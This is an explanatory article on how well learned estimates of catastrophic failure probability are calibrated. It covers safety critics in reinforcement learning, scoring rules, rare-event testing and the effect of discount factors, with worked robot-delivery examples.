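# How well calibrated are learned estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure?

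## What does it mean for an estimated failure probability to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about ten of them, the forecasts are calibrated. The idea comes from meteorology, but researchers in statistics and machine learning now apply it to any system that outputs a probability. It matters for AI safety because many AI systems contain or produce a number that engineers read as the chance of a disastrous outcome, such as a crash or a harmful answer. Training alone doesn't guarantee that this number matches how often the outcome happens.

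### A robot, a staircase and three numbers

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might occasionally fall down the stairs. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the robot is an *agent* and the building is its environment. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. One delivery attempt is an *episode*, which ends when the robot delivers the parcel or falls. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as other examples. During an episode the robot collects rewards, say +10 for delivering a parcel and −1,000 for falling. A *value function* is a learned prediction of how much more reward the robot will collect from a given situation if it keeps following a given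 policy.

A value function becomes a *safety critic* when the reward is replaced with a failure signal that is 1 at the moment of a fall and 0 the rest of the time. An episode ends at the first fall, so the signal adds up to either 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of a fall. People therefore read a critic's output as a probability. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained such a critic for robots that could fall over or drop an object. They describe its output as an estimate of the probability of future failure, though this is only roughly true because their training also gives distant failures less weight.

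The designers could instead train the robot to predict a distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward of one episode. Suppose the distribution puts 98% of its weight on +10 and 2% on −1,000. Its average is −10.2, which no delivery ever earns, but the 2% looks very much like a probability of falling. If a language model plans the route, an operator can ask it how likely the robot is to fall down the stairs, and the model might print "about 3%". This is *verbalized confidence*, a probability that appears in the output as ordinary text.

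These estimates come from quite different methods, but we can compare all of them with how often the robot falls.

### What has to be fixed first

"How often the robot falls" is a definite quantity only once someone has specified the event, the policy, the range of situations and the length of time. Engineers have long known this. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, adopts an older definition of reliability as performance without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

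The event needs more care than one might expect. Does a slipped step count as a fall if the robot catches itself? Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from a safety property ψ, a precise condition on the whole course of events. For two aircraft it might be that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The failure probability is then

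P(fail) = E[1{the course of events violates ψ}],

where the term in braces switches on a 1 for a violation and a 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the disturbances that the environment may throw at the system, each weighted by its likelihood.

The policy matters because danger depends on what the robot does next. A step towards the stairs is harmless if the robot then turns left but disastrous if it lurches forward. Early in training, a robot behaves almost at random, and a critic that learns from all of this experience can rate even a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones tended to follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained their critic on runs in which it had already blocked the riskiest actions. A similar problem arises whenever one policy collects the data and another is deployed, because an estimate can be right for the old policy and wrong for the new one.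 Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) study this setting in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

The probability of failure depends on the range of situations included. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) expresses the probability of an error as a weighted sum of the error probabilities from each starting state, where each weight is the chance of starting there. In an invented example, the robot falls on 0.1% of deliveries that start on the ground floor and 5% of those that start on an upstairs landing. In a building where one delivery in ten starts upstairs, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. In a building where half do, it is 2.55%. An operator who tolerates 1% should therefore accept the same robot in the first building and refuse it in the second. The overall frequency of failure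 in the chosen population of cases is called the *base rate*.

A failure probability also depends on the period it covers. A 1% chance of falling per delivery becomes about a 63% chance of at least one fall over a hundred deliveries, if the deliveries are independent. Even a careful problem statement can be ambiguous about the period. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict from camera images whether a small racing car will be safe. They first describe the task as predicting the probability that the car stays on the track *for* the next k frames, but formally define it as the probability that the car is in a safe state *at* frame k. These are the same event only if a car that leaves the track cannot get back onto it.

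### The definition

Let X be whatever the estimator receives about a case, let Y be 1 if the failure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(X) be the probability that the estimator outputs. The estimator is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

Estimated failure probabilities are calibrated if, among all cases given the same estimate, the share that fail equals that estimate. For example, of the deliveries given a 10% chance of a fall, 10% end in one, and the same holds for every other estimate used.

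The formula conditions on the output f(X), not on the situation X, so calibration is a much weaker requirement than giving the right probability in every case. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries cross wet stairs, with an 18% chance of a fall, and the other half cross dry ones, with a 2% chance. An estimator that gives 10% to all of them is calibrated, although 10% is wrong for every delivery. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore disagree. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, because each number averages over a different set of days. They also warn that a disease predictor can be calibrated over the general population but badly off for patients with a certain medical history, if there are too few of them to affect the average much.

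It also follows that no single outcome can refute a calibrated forecast. A robot that falls after a 1% forecast may just have been unlucky. Checking calibration requires a long run of cases, which weather forecasters used from early on. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. The group from 40% to 49% held 15 forecasts, and it rained after 8 of them, or 53%. Most of the forecasts were slightly too low.

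### Ten forecasts, scored

Suppose the safety critic rates ten deliveries. It outputs 10% for five of them, and the robot falls on one. It outputs 80% for the other five, and the robot falls on three. (A real robot this clumsy would not last the morning, but the large numbers keep the arithmetic readable.)

A *reliability diagram* groups predictions into bins and plots the observed frequency of failure in each bin against the average predicted probability. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In this example, one of the two points, (10%, 20%), lies above the diagonal because the critic underestimates the danger of the deliveries it rates as safe. The other, (80%, 60%), lies below because the critic overestimates the danger of the rest. With real data, predictions are rarely identical, so the analyst has to choose the bins, which can have either equal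 widths or equal numbers of cases.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average absolute difference between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the share of cases in each bin.

ECE = (5/10) × |0.20 − 0.10| + (5/10) × |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

ECE is easy to read but can mislead, because it depends on the bins, and it means little unless its author also reports them. If all ten deliveries go into a single bin, the average prediction is 45% and the observed frequency is 40%, so the ECE is 0.05. The critic is no better than before, but its two errors are in opposite directions and now partly cancel. Very fine bins cause a different problem. Gopalan and Hu imagine two cases, one that always has the outcome and one that never does. A predictor that gives both 50% has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives 50.1% to the first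 and 49.9% to the second, its predictions are slightly closer to the truth, but the ECE rises to 0.499 because each prediction is now in its own bin and is still nearly 0.5 from the truth.

*Proper scoring rules* avoid bins altogether, by scoring each forecast against its own outcome. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast p and outcome y (Brier's own version is twice as large, because it counts both "fall" and "no fall"). Suppose the true probability is q. The expected score of a forecast p is then

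q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and since the forecaster has no influence on the last term, the best choice is p = q. For the ten deliveries:

Brier = [4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²] / 10 = 2.25 / 10 = 0.225

The *logarithmic score* is the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened). Lower is better here too.

Log score = [−4 ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 − 3 ln 0.8 − 2 ln 0.2] / 10 = 6.61 / 10 = 0.661

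The single fall after a 10% forecast contributes 2.30 of that 6.61, over a third of the total. If the critic had forecast 0%, the score would have been infinite. The Brier score for a single forecast is at most 1, so someone worried about confident assurances that turn out to be wrong may prefer the logarithmic score, although a few cases can then dominate the result.

Neither score measures calibration alone. As Silva Filho and colleagues explain, every proper score splits into a calibration loss, which comes from the gap between the forecasts and the frequencies, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same number to cases that turn out differently. The critic's Brier score of 0.225 splits into a calibration loss of 0.025 and a refinement loss of 0.200. Changing its 10% to 20% and its 80% to 60% would remove the calibration loss and leave the refinement loss unchanged. Most of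 any improvement in the Brier score may come from the refinement loss, so Mao and colleagues go too far in writing that a lower Brier score, like a lower ECE, indicates better-calibrated predictions.

### Telling dangerous cases from safe ones

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher failure probabilities to cases that fail than to cases that don't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure was given a higher failure probability than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares the critic with two other forecasters on the same ten deliveries, four of which ended in a fall.

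| Forecaster | Output | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety critic | 10% for five deliveries, 80% for five | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 | 0.661 |
| Always the base rate | 40% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Perfect order, inflated numbers | 50% for the six safe deliveries, 90% for the four falls | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.154 | 0.458 |

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which deliveries are dangerous. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) measures discrimination by how far the predictions lie from the overall average, so this forecaster scores zero. The forecaster in the bottom row separates falls from safe deliveries without a mistake but has the worst calibration of the three. Both proper scores rank that forecaster first, which is reasonable for a single verdict but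 doesn't help a reader judge whether deliveries given a 50% chance of a fall end in one half the time.

A high AUROC does not show whether a model is well calibrated, and studies often do not report calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which a measure of discrimination was reported for 63% of prediction models and a measure of calibration for only 36%.

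### Ranking options and enforcing a limit

How much this omission matters depends on how people use the estimate. Suppose a robot can take a lift with a true failure risk of 0.2%, a ramp with a risk of 3% or stairs with a risk of 8%, and its critic understates every risk tenfold, giving 0.02%, 0.3% and 0.8%. If the robot takes the route with the lowest estimated risk, it still picks the lift. Any distortion that preserves the order of the risks leaves this choice unchanged, and it leaves AUROC unchanged too. But if the robot's rule is to stop when the estimated risk exceeds 1%, all three routes pass, including the stairs, whose true risk is eight times the limit. With a critic that overstates every risk tenfold, the robot would reject all three routes, even the lift, which the critic would put at 2%.

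A robot can rely on a ranking of routes by uncalibrated failure probabilities only if it chooses by risk alone. If it also has to consider speed, it needs to know how much more dangerous the quicker route is, so calibration matters.

Fixed limits are common. Srinivasan and colleagues set an action's probability to zero when the critic's output for it exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a similar critic determines when a recovery policy takes over from the task policy. Corso and colleagues describe the same logic for whole systems, which testers may accept if the failure probability is below an acceptable level.

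The limit usually reflects a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of one false alarm and one miss. Stopping at 1% is therefore right if a fall is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, since 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. But the formula assumes that when the estimator gives 1%, the probability of a fall really is 1%. Gopalan and Hu show that if predictions are perfectly calibrated, a person who treats each one as the true probability makes the best decisions possible from that number alone, however the two errors are weighted. If the predictions are miscalibrated, there is always some weighting for which treating them as true probabilities leads to worse decisions than the predictions allow.

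Calibration compares the estimated probability with how often failures occur when the estimator gives that estimate, ignoring anything else known about the situation. In a building with a base rate of 0.6%, an estimator that always outputs 0.6% is calibrated, but a robot that stops only when the estimate exceeds a higher limit will never stop, even at the top of a wet staircase. For such a limit to work, the estimator must also discriminate, giving higher estimates in more dangerous situations.

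Gopalan and Hu show that when calibration is imperfect and payoffs run from 0 to 1, trusting the predictions loses at most twice the ECE. On that scale a fall loses 0.99 and a needless stop loses 0.01, so a robot that stopped on every delivery would lose at most 0.01 each time. An ECE of 0.01, which most people would call excellent, allows a loss of 0.02, twice the most the robot could lose by always stopping. An estimator that outputs 0.5% for every delivery when the true rate is 1.5% also has an ECE of 0.01, and it would make the robot go every time when it should stop. Such errors are easier to overlook when failures are rarer.

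## How can calibration be tested when failures are rare?

Suppose a delivery robot falls on 1 delivery in 10,000, and its safety critic always outputs 1 in a million. The critic is wrong by a factor of 100. Its expected calibration error is

ECE = |0.0001 − 0.000001| = 0.000099,

which looks superb. A critic that always outputs zero does almost as well, at 0.0001, while one that outputs 3 in 10,000, only three times too high, does worse, at 0.0002. ECE measures absolute gaps, and an underestimate of a tiny rate can never be far from it in absolute terms. However badly a critic understates a rate of 1 in 10,000, its ECE cannot exceed 0.0001.

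### What the scoring rules register

The Brier score has the same weakness. A forecaster who knows the true rate has an expected score of 0.00009999. The critic's squared error adds about 0.00000001, which makes its score about 0.01% worse. The expected logarithmic score is 0.00102 for the forecaster and 0.00138 for the critic, which is 35% worse.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a case where the Brier score ranks the forecast most people would call worse above the better one. An event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says it will never happen, another says 1 in 400, and the first gets the better score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, state more generally that if the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast more than twice the true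 probability. They illustrate this with a true probability of 0.001, comparable to one estimate of the chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster.

Jewson concludes that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score, but the score is still proper, and he admits that his argument rests on intuition. Serafini and colleagues say more cautiously that the choice of score should depend on the task, and that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can be fatal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. That score seems the right choice for a critic whose output has to stay below a fixed limit.

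But even the logarithmic score reveals the critic's error only if the robot falls. A run of 10,000 deliveries has a 37% chance of containing no falls. In that case, the critic scores 0.000001 per delivery and a forecaster who knows the true rate scores 0.0001, so the critic gets the better (lower) score despite its worse estimate.

### How many episodes a test needs

If episodes are independent and each fails with probability q, the chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

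q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a robot makes n deliveries without a fall, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Testers therefore need 30,000 deliveries without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the robot falls on no more than 1 delivery in 10,000. Changing the confidence level changes only the constant, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out for small medical trials. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

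The bound is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can lead to large errors. If a robot completes 1,000 deliveries without any of ten kinds of accident, the bound for each kind is 0.3%, and adding them gives 3%. But the bound on the total is also 0.3%, because the robot had no accident of any kind. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such deliberately cautious numbers can backfire in later calculations, and recommends a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on what experts already know. When there are no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 deliveries without a failure, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

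Measuring a rate takes far more data than bounding it. The observed frequency of failure has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative standard error, which for small q is

√((1 − q)/(nq)) ≈ 1/√(nq).

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If 1 in 10,000 episodes ends in failure, observing that many would take about a million episodes.

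Catching a hundredfold error doesn't require a precise estimate of the failure rate. If the robot falls once in 10,000 deliveries on average, a test of 30,000 deliveries has a 95% chance of including at least one fall. If the critic's estimate of 1 in a million were right, that chance would be only 3%. One fall would therefore be strong evidence against the critic's estimate, although it would do little to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

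### Checking estimates state by state

A useful critic gives different estimates in different situations. This makes it harder to test than one that always outputs the same number, because testing each group of similar predictions requires failures within that group.

| Predicted failure probability | Clean episodes needed for a 95% upper bound at that level | Episodes needed for about 100 failures, if the prediction is right |
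|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

The 3/n rule applies to each group separately. If 3,000 deliveries pass without a fall but only 100 of them crossed wet stairs, the upper bound on the fall rate is 0.1% overall and 3% on wet stairs. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how the same rule applies to separate age and gender groups when a trial records no case of a side effect.

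Merging the groups reduces the data needed but can hide errors. Suppose the critic predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall for 500,000 deliveries and a 1 in a million chance for another 500,000. The testers should expect about 50 falls if both predictions are right, and about 55 if the second group is ten times as dangerous as predicted. Chance alone moves the total by about 7 either way, so they would not notice a tenfold error in half the predictions.

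High risk estimates are also hard to check, because they are rare. A thousand deliveries with a 10% risk would produce about 100 falls, but if the critic gives such a high estimate only once in 10,000 deliveries, collecting that thousand takes 10 million deliveries. Counting the new estimate the critic makes at every step doesn't help much, because all the steps of one delivery share one outcome and so aren't independent tests. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to recover the true rate, can reduce the number of deliveries needed if testers know roughly which cases are dangerous.

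### Calibration in the tail

Testers have more to work with when outcomes differ in size. Millimetres of rain or the repair bill after a fall can be moderately bad as well as disastrous, and moderately bad outcomes are more common. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study forecasts of this kind, which give a whole probability distribution for the outcome. They choose a high threshold t and ask whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts imply:

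occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

An occurrence ratio of 2 means that outcomes above the threshold t happen twice as often as predicted. The second check is for severity. Among the outcomes above t, a tenth should land in the top tenth of what the forecast predicted for that range, another tenth in the next tenth, and so on. A forecast is *tail calibrated* if, as t rises towards the largest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the outcomes above t spread evenly across these tenths. Both checks are needed because a forecast that makes every extreme outcome ten times too unlikely can still be right about how severe those outcomes are once they occur.

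The usual calibration check is similar but covers the whole distribution. A tenth of all outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Passing it doesn't guarantee tail calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose errors cancel this way. In a version of their example with temperatures, the true temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 degrees. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin. On heads he predicts a temperature spread evenly from −10 to 10, and on tails one spread evenly from 0 to 20. The outcome always lands in the upper half of the first forecast and the lower half of the second, so over many days the outcomes fill all the tenths equally and he passes. But the true chance of exceeding a threshold of 9 degrees is 10%, while he gives 5% on heads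 and 55% on tails, an average of 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one third, and it falls towards zero as the threshold approaches 10.

Allen and colleagues prove that a forecast that meets a stricter form of calibration is also tail calibrated. This form requires that on all the days with the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast, which extends the condition E[Y | f(X)] = f(X) from one event to a whole distribution. The coin-tossing forecaster fails this requirement. Allen and colleagues note that it is hard to check in practice, so forecasters tend to rely on weaker checks.

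They also tested real rain forecasts, using 81,548 pairs of one-day-ahead forecasts and measurements from 112 European weather stations. Two statistical corrections of the same weather model both looked reliable overall. One assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution and gave far too little probability to heavy rain. The other used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail, and did much better on heavy rain. Yet the logistic version was about 1% better on the proper score used to fit both methods, so someone choosing by that score would have picked the forecasts that gave too little probability to heavy rain.

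Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They add that combining several scores doesn't solve the problem. Their own diagnostics still need data. About one measurement in 200 exceeded the rain study's highest threshold, 15 millimetres, and even the better method failed three of its six formal tests at the 5% level. A check at 1 in 200 supports probability estimates near 1 in a million only if the tail keeps the same shape between those levels.

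### Scoring only the disasters

Even when failures are rare, a test of calibration has to include the critic's predictions before successful deliveries as well as those before failures. A critic that outputs 100% before every delivery would score perfectly on the failures alone, because that test leaves out its false alarms.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. One forecaster knows everything that can be known about the outcome in advance. Another, the "extremist", has the same knowledge but always shifts the forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. On all cases, the first has a logarithmic score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the first scores 2.30 and the extremist 1.88.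 Using a proper score doesn't prevent this, because selecting cases by outcome makes the score improper. The reversal occurs only when outcomes are hard to predict. When the forecasters' shared information was good enough, the better forecaster scored better even on the extreme cases.

Giving failures extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If every failure counts k times as much as a non-failure, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer q but

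kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If failures are weighted 100 times as heavily as successes (k = 100) and the true failure rate is 0.01%, the forecast that scores best is 0.99%, almost a hundred times too high. A critic trained with this weighting is likely to give inflated probabilities unless its developer corrects for the weighting afterwards.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead. An incident review can do this by collecting every delivery on which the critic gave a similar warning, including those that ended safely. Researchers who want to emphasize extremes can give more weight to a range of thresholds, rather than to the cases that turned out badly. A score of this type again ranked the better forecaster first, 0.018 to 0.575. This weighting may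 not be worth the trouble, since in several of their simulations the ordinary logarithmic score detected bad forecasts at least as well.

### Losses built for tiny probabilities

Researchers who know the true rate, or have a good reference value for it, can compare an estimate with that rate instead of waiting for failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They needed a measure that depends on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so that a tenfold error counts equally at both ends of the range.

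The simplest candidate is squared error in log space, (ln p − ln q)², where p is the estimate and q is the true probability. It treats a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate alike, but it is not a proper scoring rule. If an estimator has narrowed the failure rate to either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, with equal probability, the chance of failure is the average of the two, about 1 in 20,000. But the estimate with the lowest average log-space squared error is 1 in 100,000, which is five times too low.

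Wu and Hilton's main measure was the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

D = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1,

which also depends only on the ratio but is proper. Let the true rate again be 1 in 10,000. For an estimate of 1 in 100,000, q/p is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For an estimate of 1 in 1,000, q/p is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The underestimate costs nearly five times as much, which may be what a safety engineer wants, but the formula offers no way to change it. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and many estimators of rare events do return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment.

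Their alternative, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, is easiest to understand through limits like the robot's 1%. Suppose the robot stops whenever its estimate exceeds a limit t, where a needless stop costs t and a fall costs 1 − t. If the true risk is q, stopping costs t(1 − q) on average and going costs (1 − t)q, so the wrong choice loses the difference, |t − q|. An estimate p leads to the wrong choice exactly when t lies between p and q. Adding up these losses over all such limits, with a weight ω(t) for how much each limit matters, gives

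B(q | p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) ω(t) dt.

Every smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to some choice of ω. With a constant weight, B is half the squared error. So the Brier score treats all limits from 0 to 1 as equally important, and since hardly any of them lie near 1 in 10,000, it barely registers errors there. Parulekar and Liu use the weight

ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

which is largest near zero. The exponent α controls the asymmetry. Underestimates cost more than equally large overestimates if α is above 1.5, and less if it is below. At α = 2, with ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0, so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty.

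To make errors comparable across rare and very rare events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2). If ε is negligible, the result depends only on the ratio r = p/q. At α = 1.5 it is

2√r + 2/√r − 4,

which is 2.96 for both r = 0.1 and r = 10. At α = 3 it is ½(1/r − 1)², which gives 40.5 for the tenfold underestimate and 0.405 for the overestimate. The table sets these values beside the other measures, for a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

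| Measure | Estimate of 1 in 100,000 | Estimate of 1 in 1,000 | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0000000081 | 0.00000081 | 0.00000001 |
| Log-space squared error | 5.30 | 5.30 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | finite, depends on ε |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | finite, depends on ε |

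Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where false alarms matter less. When they compared several estimators of rare language-model outputs, changing α changed which one ranked first. The penalty for an estimate of zero also depends on the choice of ε. At α = 2, the penalty is about 993 if ε is a thousandth of the true rate and about 9,990 if ε is a ten-thousandth, although they report that their rankings held over a wide range of ε.

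Multiplying by q^(α−2) can reward an uncertain estimator for misstating the probability of failure, which they don't discuss. They argue that it creates no such incentive because the total loss is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth, but this assumes that the estimator knows the truth. Suppose it considers 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally likely, so that the actual chance of failure is their average, about 1 in 20,000. At α = 1.5, it minimizes its expected loss by answering 1 in 100,000, exactly as with log-space squared error. At α = 3, its best answer is about 1 in 10,000, twice the actual chance. The best answer is the average at α = 2, where the extra factor disappears.

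All these losses also depend on the accuracy of the reference rate. Wu and Hilton estimated their reference rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and Parulekar and Liu reused those rates. For an output with a probability of 1 in a billion, that many inputs produce about four occurrences, so the reference rate has a relative standard error of about 48%.

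## Does a safety critic's output equal a probability of failure?

The most common method trains a safety critic to output a number other than the probability that the robot will fall. Even a critic that learned its target perfectly could therefore give badly miscalibrated estimates of how often the robot falls.

### Training a critic

The common method comes from SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in 2020. Learning a separate estimate of risk was not new, and they cite work by Geibel and Wysotzki from 2005. But *Recovery RL* adopted their approach, and others built on it in turn. The critic should satisfy

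Q(s, a) = E[c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the output for a robot that takes action a in situation s. As before, the failure signal c is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If the robot stays upright, it reaches a new situation s′, where its policy chooses an action a′. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a future failure once for every step of delay. Researchers call an equation of this kind, which expresses a value through the value one step later, a Bellman equation. (Srinivasan and colleagues attach c to the situation instead of the step, which multiplies every value before a fall by one more γ.)

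The factor (1 − c) excludes everything after the first fall, so the total can never exceed 1. Without it, the critic adds up every dangerous step. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) omits the factor and converts a limit of danger on 10% of steps into a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 on the critic's output. This output is a discounted count of dangerous steps, which can exceed 1 and so isn't a probability.

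The critic is a neural network, and training moves its output towards a target, the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose it outputs 5% for one step, the robot stays upright, and it outputs 8% for the next. With γ = 0.99 the target for the first step is 0.99 × 8% = 7.92%, so training raises the 5% a little. If the robot had fallen, the target would have been 100%. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains the estimator's own predictions for later steps is called *bootstrapping*. In practice a delayed copy of the network supplies those predictions, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

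Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from each step without waiting for the delivery to end, but very few of the targets are outcomes. If a robot falls once in 10,000 deliveries of 500 steps each, those deliveries supply about 5 million targets. One records a fall, about 10,000 record a safe arrival, and the rest are the critic's own predictions. Errors can spread from one prediction to the next, and noise can make the predictions consistently too high or too low.

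### What the discount factor does to the number

Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount factor to limit how far back from a failure the signal spreads. Suppose a robot has the same chance h of falling on every step and keeps walking until it falls. A perfectly trained critic then outputs the same value V at every step, and

V = h + (1 − h) γ V, so V = h / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

For h = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, V is 0.0099. The chance of a fall within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^1000 = 0.095, nearly ten times as high, and the robot is certain to fall eventually.

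If a run were stopped at random with probability 1 − γ after every step, V would be exactly the probability that the robot falls before the run stops. The table shows how the output changes when only γ changes.

| Discount factor | Output of a perfectly trained critic | Average length of the imagined run | True chance of a fall within that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0003 | 3.3 steps | 0.0003 |
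| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 steps | 0.00995 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 1,000 steps | 0.095 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 10,000 steps | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | endless | 1 |

The robot is equally dangerous in every row, but the critic's output can take almost any value depending on γ. Someone who doesn't know γ therefore can't read the output as the chance of a fall.

The first row is realistic. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 for most of their tasks and blocked an action when the critic's output exceeded 0.1. In their equation, if a fall is certain to happen seven steps later, the output is 0.7⁷ = 0.08, so the action is allowed. The actions of a robot with a constant 4.7% chance of falling on every step would also be allowed, although it would almost certainly fall within the 500 steps of an episode in their walking task. Their safety proof doesn't rule this out, because it bounds the discounted quantity. The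 proof also assumes a perfect critic.

The critic can still be useful as an alarm. Six steps before that certain fall, its output has risen to 0.12, which may leave a walking robot enough time to recover. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the discount factor and the limit by testing what worked. In one simulation, an agent took the long way round two lava pits when the limit was 0.05, but went straight between them when it was 0.2. The limit controlled how much risk the agent took, but the experiment doesn't show that 0.2 meant a 20% chance of falling in.

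Discounting causes little error when any failure that matters would happen soon. If an episode lasts at most N steps and the true probability of a fall is P, a perfectly trained critic's output lies between γ^(N−1) P and P. With γ = 0.99, the output is at most 9% too low over ten steps, but it can be up to 150 times too low over 500. Raising γ to 0.9999 keeps the error below 10% over 1,000 steps. If every episode is sure to end, setting γ = 1 makes the critic's target exactly the probability of failure.

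But high discount factors can make training harder. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that the methods they compared with their own performed significantly worse with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99.

Discounting can reverse the order of the risks, unless each option has its own constant chance of failure per step. With γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of falling on the next step gets an output of 0.05, while a 50% chance of falling 300 steps from now gets 0.5 × 0.99^299 = 0.025. A robot that picks the lower output therefore takes the option that is ten times as likely to end in a fall.

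### Repairing or removing the discount

Pan and colleagues correct for the discount by dividing it out. Let T be the number of steps until the event. The discounted value is then

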